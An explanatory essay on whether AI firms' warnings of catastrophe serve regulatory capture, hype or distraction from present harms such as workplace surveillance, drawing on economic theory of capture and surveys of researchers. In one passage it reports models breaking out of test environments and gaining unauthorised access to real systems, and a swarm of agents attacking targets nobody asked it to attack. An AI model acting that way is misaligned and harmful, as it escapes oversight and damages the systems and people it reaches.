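# Do AI Safety Warnings Serve Regulatory Capture or Distract from Harms Such as Workplace Surveillance?

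## Who warns of AI catastrophe, and what the critics say

Since 2023, the heads of several leading artificial intelligence companies have warned publicly that their technology could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. Some critics say the danger is imaginary. Others say the warnings benefit the companies by helping them win favourable rules, advertising their products, or distracting reporters and legislators from harms that AI does now, such as the use of software to monitor workers. These critics come from the political left and right, some work in the AI industry, and they agree on little except that the companies have something to gain.

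### Terms

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Extinction risk is the narrower case in which everyone dies. If people survived but machines permanently held all real power, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. Catastrophic risk is broader and covers mass death or very large damage, whether or not humanity could recover. Most laws on the most capable AI models use this category, which suits legislators because they can attach a number of deaths or a sum of money to it.

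Near-term harms, despite their name, are harms that AI systems already cause. For example, a landlord rejects a tenant because of a biased score, a fabricated story spreads before an election, or an employer's software logs every pause at a keyboard. The last is workplace surveillance, the use of electronic tools to collect data on workers' activity, location, communications or bodies. Employers often feed this data into algorithmic management, software that assigns, rates, disciplines or dismisses workers.

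A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of two years ago is an ordinary one today. Few firms can afford to train one, so a rule that covers only frontier models applies to a handful of companies, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the hardware can then run or alter it, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models closed and sell access to them, while Meta and several Chinese companies have published weights. Politicians and journalists often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. Much of the argument about who gains from strict rules concerns these models.

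### How the warnings grew

The best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released on May 30, 2023. It declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft's chief technology officer also signed.

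The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points out that no leader of Meta signed the statement. Critics who suspect a plot against open-weight models can cite this as evidence, but other signatories fit the suspicion badly. Emad Mostaque signed as head of Stability AI, a company that gave its models' weights away, and so did the university scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had no frontier model to sell. The organisers also wrote that it was "crucial" to address the damage people already felt, and their director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation as an immediate risk.

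In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published at the start of 2026, Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", but he was still trying to calm the debate. He attacked "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and complained that some of the least sensible voices had become prominent in 2023 and 2024.

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems without authorisation. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two of "gambling with our lives". His posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon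 wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He answered that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. In an interview in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared what the race would push it to do later.

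Within days, Amodei published his own warning. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and Amodei gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about that summer. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That risk is catastrophic rather than existential, although Amodei expected the possible damage to keep growing. He proposed placing outside inspectors in the companies, coordination among firms with government help, and eventually talks with rival states.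 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation.

Company leaders worry about AI catastrophe, but so do many people with no AI products to sell. In 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics without a company affiliation. More than half of those surveyed put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or higher, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). A poll of researchers cannot show that the fear is justified, only that it is shared outside the industry.

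### Capture, hype and distraction

Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing in September 2026 to sell shares to the public, and reporters began to ask what the two companies stood to gain from frightening people, as in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Critics have offered three answers, often together: that the warnings bring favourable regulation, that they advertise the product, and that they divert attention. Alexander separates the charges in the same way and calls all of them "clearly false". They still deserve separate treatment, because evidence for one may not support the others.

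Critics most often accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture by scaring legislators. Capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence on policymakers leads to policy that is against the public interest. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He held the company principally responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said hurt start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

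Before Sacks, Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that some chief executives would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source competition. He published it a week after the extinction statement of 2023. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting "regulatory capture of the AI industry". Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, has made similar arguments against heavy regulation. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) suggests that the suspicion was common among Republicans in Washington by the autumn of 2026. It found them dismissing the warnings as a money grab. Critics also told Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, that the safety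 push would sideline American firms that favour open models.

*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published that autumn in The Patriot Post under the name of the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, argues that a large company can easily absorb the cost of safety audits but a start-up cannot. Erickson discloses at the end that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the column. It illustrates the accusation of regulatory capture well, but its factual claims need to be checked against other sources.

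These critics have interests too. Strict rules could hurt the start-ups in Andreessen's portfolio, and they could have hurt Meta's open-weight models while LeCun worked there. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warning because he runs Anthropic has to discount the critics' objections for the same reason.

Some critics call the warnings hype, meaning that they impress customers and investors, since a program powerful enough to end the world can presumably also do routine office work. Unlike regulatory capture, which depends on frightening legislators, hype can succeed without any new law. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, made this case in *Scientific American* in August 2023, arguing that regulators need research into real harms and not "glorified press releases about existential risks". Their book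 *The AI Con* (2025) treats the promise of paradise and the threat of doom as two sides of the same coin.

Coxon anticipated this charge and wrote in his post that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He still holds equity in OpenAI, though.

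Bender and Hanna also make the charge of distraction, which brings workplace surveillance into the dispute. Their 2023 article lists harms that AI already causes, including discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wages lost to algorithmic management. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin and Zurich that studies automated decisions, also argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom such systems are hurting today. The distraction hypothesis is the general claim that talk of existential risk reduces concern about near-term harms, or action on them. The motive behind a warning doesn't determine whether it has this effect, and even an honest warning could crowd out a hearing on warehouse monitoring.

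Another suspicion fits none of these labels well. Anthropic and OpenAI spend investors' money quickly, and *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that this, more than safety, could be why they want a slowdown. The warnings would then be cover for a truce between two competitors that want to stop outspending each other.

### Too much regulation or too little

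People who distrust the warnings disagree about their effects, though they often sound like allies. Sacks fears too much regulation. When Amodei asked for a coordinated slowdown, Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down on their own, and he accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also rejected any government approval system that would replace product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for the damage their products cause. Constantin (2026) reported the exchange in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Sacks told CBS News that the public mood was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

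Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, feared that the same essay would lead to too little regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he asked, "Should the AI industry be permitted to police and regulate itself?" Amodei had compared his proposed inspectors to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Karpf objected in the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. Timothy Noah argued in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) that Trump was a fool to think no regulation was needed, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

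The two complaints cannot both be true of the same rule, but both could be true if a company asked for a costly approval process in one bill and worked to weaken liability in another. Finding out whether any company does this requires examining the bills and the lobbying behind them. The camps are closer on remedies than their language suggests. Sacks wants existing product liability to discipline the companies, and Wimbish and Dayen ask why Congress should panic when the government could use laws it already has.

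The aims of hype and regulatory capture can also conflict. A company that persuades legislators its product is too dangerous for general release has given some of its customers a reason to wait. LeCun's more recent remarks are hard to reconcile with his 2023 accusation of scheming. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun, who has since left Meta to start a company, said in October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and that Amodei was "deluded". Calling Amodei deluded implies that he believes his own warnings, which is a different charge from scheming, even though his belief may still be worth a great deal to his company.

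None of these accusations settles whether the risk is real, and a real risk would not clear the companies, since they could exploit a true warning as easily as a false one. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still does not want him to hold so much power. LeCun's "zero concerns", by contrast, is a claim about what AI systems can do, so he has to defend it with arguments about those systems, not with lobbying records. Readers can use lobbying records, statutes and experiments on public opinion to judge how the warnings affect policy and public attention without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

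## What regulatory capture is, and how a warning could lead to it

David Sacks and Yann LeCun both used "regulatory capture" as an accusation. Economists and political scientists have studied capture for more than half a century, and most of them would want more evidence of it than a company's support for a law.

### Regulation as something an industry acquires

Their debate starts from George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated ...". An industry can want four things from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, restrictions on substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Stigler expected most industries to want control over entry more than money, since a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. He pointed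 out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since 1938.

Voters put up with this because each of them loses only a little. It takes time to learn about an oil import quota and even more to fight it, so a driver who pays slightly more for fuel does nothing, while the oil companies have a strong reason to organise.

Stigler claimed more than his evidence supported. He tested his theory on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists, and conceded that the results were "not robust". A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. Stigler also didn't think that the biggest firms always win. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest got 3.8%, because small firms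 have more influence in politics than in the market. The same may be true of AI start-ups with rich and politically active investors.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added an explanation of how such rules win public support. When Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that people from the affected industries sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly ones. He compared them to bootleggers who supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they wanted the customers. Baptists campaigned for the same laws because they thought drinking was wrong. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that durable social regulation needs both groups, with the Baptists making the moral case and the bootleggers putting money behind it. His account can hold even if the Baptists are sincere and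 right about drinking.

Yandle's example of the northern spotted owl shows how large the bootlegger's reward can be. In the early 1990s, rules to protect the bird closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices soared and its profit in one quarter was 81% higher than a year earlier. Yandle advises reading the details of a rule, because bootleggers care more about those than about the principle. Typical signs of their influence are stricter limits for new plants than for old ones and a requirement to use a particular technology.

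The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has applied the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. The fit is imperfect because Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both warn about AI and sell it. Yandle had also seen groups combine the two roles, and he described them as bootleggers in Baptist costumes. After the Kyoto climate agreement of 1997, for example, American corn growers defended their ethanol subsidy by celebrating Earth Day.

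### How a cost for everyone can help one firm

A rule that costs a company money can still leave it richer. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows that a dominant firm gains if the rule raises the price it can charge by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no rival goes out of business, whereas a price war requires losses now in the hope of profits later. The paper mentions mandatory product standards, which can exclude competitors at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

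*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that the strategy can be profitable even when the rule costs every firm the same. Suppose three identical firms each earn $9 million a year before fixed costs of $6 million, leaving each a profit of $3 million. With only two firms, competition would be weaker and each would earn $16 million before fixed costs. A new rule now adds $3 million to each firm's fixed costs. All three only break even, so one leaves the market, and the remaining two make $7 million each, more than double their old profit. Customers pay higher prices. The firm that lobbied for the rule can expect a rival to leave, since it would be unlikely to lobby for a rule that it expected to drive it out.

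Real competitors also differ in size. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $5 million a year in audits, reports and legal advice. That is 0.01% of revenue for a firm with $50 billion in revenue, but 25% for a firm with $20 million, which few firms could survive. Legislators can respond by exempting firms with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Burden without the exemption | Burden with the exemption |
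|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | none |
| $400 million | 1.25% | none |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With the exemption, the small start-up pays nothing. The company that pays the most relative to its size is one that has just passed the exemption threshold. It pays 1% of its revenue, a hundred times the giant's share. If its profit margin is 5%, the rule takes a fifth of its profit, which hurts the company but doesn't put it out of business. So the exemption removes most of the giant's advantage over start-ups and leaves a smaller one over mid-sized challengers.

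The example depends on the cost being fixed. If the cost grew with the number of models a company released or users it had, large firms would bear more of it. Revenue is also an awkward measure for this industry, because a laboratory with billions from investors and hardly any sales would be exempt. Actual AI laws use various thresholds, and each requires a new calculation.

### Capture through weak rules

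In all these cases, capture works through strict rules, which benefit established firms because newcomers cannot afford to meet them. Firms can also capture policy by obtaining lax rules, narrow rules or none. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (2014), call this "corrosive" capture and think it is now probably much more common in the United States than capture through strict rules. They explain that since the 1970s, health, safety and environmental regulation has grown, and agencies devoted to a single industry have become rarer. Companies facing health, safety and environmental regulation mostly want less of it.

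Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews theories of how firms influence regulators, including through officials' hopes for industry jobs, lobbyists' selective information, and outright pressure. He found the evidence on capture's causes and consequences "scarce", and eight years later Moss and Carpenter thought this was still broadly true. They also describe cultural capture, a term from the legal scholar James Kwak, in which regulators come to share the industry's worldview and help it in good faith. An official who learns from AI companies how dangerous their models are may also learn from them which remedies are practical.

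### Telling capture from lobbying and luck

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues define a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused that harm. It is therefore not capture when a company successfully lobbies for a good rule, or when a legislature mistakenly adopts a bad one without industry influence. They add that officials need some contact with companies, especially in AI, where companies have much of the expertise.

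A firm may also profit from a rule it did nothing to obtain, or from one that serves the public well. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. American law requires drug makers to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large established companies can afford more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs drove out many smaller banks. Either law might still be worth having despite its effect on smaller firms.

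Scholars have often inferred regulatory capture from who benefited from a decision. Carpenter and Moss (2014) object in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that this makes capture plausible but does not prove it. Their book re-examines the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to expand the range of broadcast frequencies. The refusal suited existing stations, and historians have commonly attributed it to their quiet influence. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted the decision, because it kept costs down and protected the quality of reception.

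Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a rule would bring the public $100 million in benefits at a cost of $60 million, a net gain of $40 million. If industry influence destroys $10 million of value, the public is still $30 million ahead, and Moss and Carpenter would call this weak capture. If influence destroys $50 million of value, the public is $10 million worse off than with no rule. This is strong capture, which they suspect is rare. The distinction matters because only strong capture justifies scrapping the rule.

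All these definitions rely on "the public interest", and people disagree about what that is. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging regulators by the statutes Congress has passed, so that capture has happened when they serve the industry instead of the statute. This test works for an agency enforcing an existing law, but it helps little when the dispute is over what the law should say, as it usually is with AI.

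### What AI policy experts feared

Wei and colleagues also asked people who follow AI policy whether capture was happening. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with researchers and staff of think tanks or advocacy groups, but also with one current and one former congressional staffer. They did not approach anyone who was then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI.

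In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers discuss and in what terms, as an important channel of industry influence. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research in 10.

The examples behind the figure for agenda-setting mostly count against the critics of the warnings who might cite it. Interviewees described companies arguing against regulation by telling officials that it would mean losing an arms race with China, or that open-source AI drives economic growth. One interviewee, an AI ethics researcher, did describe something close to distraction, but said it was attention to text and image generators, not to extinction, that let policymakers overlook AI in policing, the military and surveillance.

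Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those played the idea down. One said that AI developers were not trying to build regulatory barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reasoning looks weaker now that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to sell shares. The other said that barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars.

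When companies did ask for regulation, the interviewees disagreed about why. A policy analyst thought that some firms believed public safety should come first. The former congressional staffer suspected large companies of wanting to turn their existing practices into law so that they would spend little more while competitors had to catch up, which is the strategy Salop and Scheffman described.

Most of the experts interviewed in early 2024 did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. There was little to capture, since no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was then enforcing rules written for such systems. The interviews also predate most of the legislation now in dispute.

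A newer study also finds the industry arguing mainly against regulation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the ways companies influence policy into 27 types and counted 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it is against the national interest. If the industry usually tried to frighten legislators, we would expect fear to feature more prominently. The evidence is modest, because 75 of the articles came from one news agency, Reuters, and the researchers say they did not measure how much capture occurs.

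### Why safety rules may be especially exposed

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture and that few writers have examined the problem in any detail. He defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. He accepts that researchers, politicians and the public support safety rules, but urges caution about how governments write them.

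Other work on capture suggests why safety rules might be vulnerable. Such rules have a strong moral case, like the one Yandle's Baptists supplied, and few politicians want to vote against preventing a disaster. A handful of companies dominate frontier AI, and Stigler guessed that concentrated industries can put more resources into campaigns for legislation. The companies also know far more about their models than officials do, and several people interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies exploited this, for example by withholding information about training data. Finally, if a rule is meant to prevent an event that has never happened, nobody can tell from the record whether it works.

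However, a regulator can rely on a company's knowledge without being captured. Moss and Carpenter cite a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which regulators of a complex industry try to serve the public but make decisions that favour business because they need its information. The public may still do better under those decisions than under a ban or no regulation.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws a much broader conclusion. He describes a cycle, repeated from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a new technology, come to fear it, and then pass laws that entrench established firms. He would rather let courts apply general law on fraud, injury and contract. He also objects to laws on algorithmic decision-making and targeted advertising, so critics who use his argument against catastrophic-risk laws would also be arguing against the new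 protections they want for monitored workers. Moss and Carpenter do not think capture by itself justifies deregulation, since a rule that industry has influenced may still do more good than harm.

### The capture argument, premise by premise

A warning could lead to capture in a few steps. An executive says that AI might kill millions of people, and legislators who had been thinking about something else decide to act. They need advice, and the executive's company has experts and a safety policy ready to copy. If the resulting law demands what the company already does and its rivals cannot afford, the outcome is capture through strict rules. If legislators are so reassured by the company's candour that they settle for voluntary promises, it is capture through weak rules. In both versions, the accusation rests on four premises:

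1. The leading AI companies would gain from certain rules.
2. Their leaders' warnings of catastrophe make those rules likelier.
3. The companies seek those rules.
4. The rules harm the public.

All four conditions have to be true of the same rule. If a critic shows that Anthropic would profit from a licensing system, that its warnings led to a transparency law, and that it lobbied against a liability bill, the critic has not shown capture in any of the three cases, because each finding is about a different rule.

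The best evidence that the leading companies gain would be a rule that costs them little and puts a serious rival at a disadvantage. A rule that bound only the leaders and delayed their products would be evidence against it. Equal compliance costs would not settle the question, for the reason Hviid and Olczak give. The interviewee who dismissed barriers to entry had a point about frontier models, because if training one costs $1 billion, a $5 million compliance bill adds only half a percent. That argument does not apply to a start-up that adapts someone else's open-weight model, if the rule covers such companies.

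If executives' warnings influence legislation, legislators might cite them when introducing a bill, or revive a stalled bill soon after a prominent warning. Timing alone would be weak evidence of industry influence, because academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio issue similar warnings and may have persuaded the legislators instead. Evidence that a bill's sponsors had drafted it before the executives spoke would count against the executives' influence. So would evidence that the warnings made legislators more suspicious of the companies, as with the Republicans whom Raw Story described.

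Letters, amendments and lobbying disclosures can show what a company asked for. A company that fought a strict bill cannot have been seeking capture through that bill, although it may have wanted a weaker one. A company's leaders can believe their own warnings and still ask for a law that would increase its profits, so their sincerity matters little here.

An incriminating document would help show regulatory capture but could not prove it by itself. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because it could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted, not what the commission did.

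**Harm to the public.** Fewer competitors and higher prices would support this premise, as would an audit requirement that catches no dangerous models. But a safety rule can raise prices and still be worthwhile, so this premise, unlike the other three, depends on the size of the danger. Suppose a rule costs the public $1 billion a year in higher prices and lost innovation, and the disaster it guards against would do $500 billion of damage. If the rule lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by one percentage point, the expected benefit is $5 billion a year and the public gains. If it lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, the expected benefit is $500 million a year and the public loses.

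Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, but a critic who says a rule is worse than no rule has to take a view on it. Weak capture is easier to show. The critic can compare the rule with an otherwise identical one that lacks the clause the company asked for, and ask whether that clause makes anyone safer.

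## Whether the warnings are sincere, and how far that matters

In his October 2026 essay, Alexander argues that the executives are sincere. His reasons are that experts outside the AI companies worry as much as those inside, that the executives gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, and that a plot to profit from them would be "incredibly dumb". Readers can check much of this against what people said and did at the time.

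### What Amodei and Altman said before they had companies

The record is clearest for Dario Amodei. On October 27, 2013, he joined a discussion of strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the view that an AI far more capable than any human could destroy humanity. The transcript is 62 pages long. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time, and he did not co-found Anthropic until 2021.

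By 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI, and he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he mainly worked on safety. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and he hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI labs might eventually work with an international body like NATO. Amodei's proposal of September 2026, for coordination among firms and later talks with rival states, is much the same idea. He had both the fear and the remedy in mind four years before he had his own company to protect.

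Hedley's story is also evidence about whether the warnings are hype. He told *The New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, could not see how the plan would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money and win. Hedley was not a neutral source, since Amodei had hired him. But if talk of catastrophe had been an obvious way to make money, Brockman should have been among the first to notice.

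Sam Altman's sincerity is harder to judge. In a blog post of February 2015 he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes to show that company leaders understand the danger. OpenAI did not exist until that December, but by May Altman was proposing a new AI lab to Elon Musk, who was already warning about AI in public and became one of OpenAI's main early donors. Musk, who has a rival AI company, alleged in a 2024 lawsuit that Altman had exploited this fear to win his support. Altman may have meant what he wrote in the post, but he had something to gain when he wrote it.

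Altman has also changed his tone. In November 2023, less than six months after he signed the extinction statement, he told an interviewer that he did not think "we're all going to go extinct". Alexander's phrase "the exact same warnings" fits Amodei much better than Altman.

Even Amodei's record rules out only the charge that he invented the danger once he had something to sell. It doesn't show why he spoke up when he did in 2026, or why he chose the remedies he did. A surgeon may have believed in an operation since medical school and still recommend it more often when a hospital pays by the operation. A reputation for caution can help an AI company attract researchers who would refuse to work for a careless one, and reassure investors, officials and business customers. Amodei could now benefit a good deal from a belief that earned him nothing in 2013.

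### Experts and employees

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. In 2023 Hinton estimated a 10% to 50% chance that AI would destroy humanity, and Bengio estimated a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton worked at Google until he quit that year. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate for extinction, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). LeCun, who now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, has the largest commercial interest of the three and is the least worried.

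Some former employees risked money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Paul Christiano, who had worked with Amodei on safety at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Both men founded organisations that would have less to do if the danger were imaginary, so they have interests too, but a nonprofit offers less financial reward than shares in OpenAI.

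People who still work at the companies have given up less. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's resignation post, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and the figure soon made headlines (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). His colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, and promised that the fear was not marketing. Zeteo asked whether Thomas and his colleagues would do so once the share sale brought in billions. The question is fair because nobody had offered Thomas that trade.

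The worry extends well beyond a few outspoken people. In July 2026, before Coxon resigned, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI progress would outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow that progress. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A marketing plan would be hard to keep secret among so many people, especially when some of them leave angry.

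Agreement among AI company employees is weaker evidence that the danger is real. People who fear AI may join these companies hoping to make it safer, and then work with others who did the same. This kind of selection can produce very large differences in opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose median estimate of the risk before the event was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The later date and different wording may explain some of the gap, but people who go to an event about existential risk are probably already worried. At an AI company, such selection would make employees' fear more likely to be sincere but their agreement less informative.

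### What surveys of researchers can show

Surveys reach people who have neither joined a frontier company nor signed a statement. Alexander relies on a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In that survey, 72% of the researchers also wanted safety research to have more priority. Much more is public about the previous round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes how 2,778 researchers answered questions in October 2023 about the pace and effects of AI progress. All of them had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

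One question asked how likely advances in AI were to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. Alexander's "over half", from the following year, is at or just above the top of that range, and may reflect the choice of question as well as growing concern.

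Only about 15% of the people invited took part. Worried researchers might have been more likely to answer, which would inflate the results. Grace responds to this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The team wrote to about 20,000 authors and offered payment, and the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit when extinction came up. The best check is the group of respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm, and their median was also 5%.

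This is a good defence of the sample, but the questions could still be leading. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the wording and connects the survey to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. A respondent who has never considered extinction may write down 5% because zero seems arrogant. AI Impacts tests several versions of the question to measure the effect of wording, but every version prompts people to think about disaster.

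In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% gave answers in a separate category for alignment and human control. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and they object to surveys that treat AI scientists as forecasters.

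Their response rate was lower than Grace's. They report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or about 4%. The two surveys are also more compatible than their titles suggest. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and think it worth guarding against, yet worry more about misinformation.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that industry respondents were slightly less alarmed than academics, the opposite of what we would expect if the fear were mainly a message promoted by companies. Asked whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks, industry respondents averaged 3.57 on an agreement scale from 1 to 5, and academics averaged 3.27. Only about 18 of the 111 respondents worked in industry, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. Overall, 77% agreed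 that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought that people overstate them.

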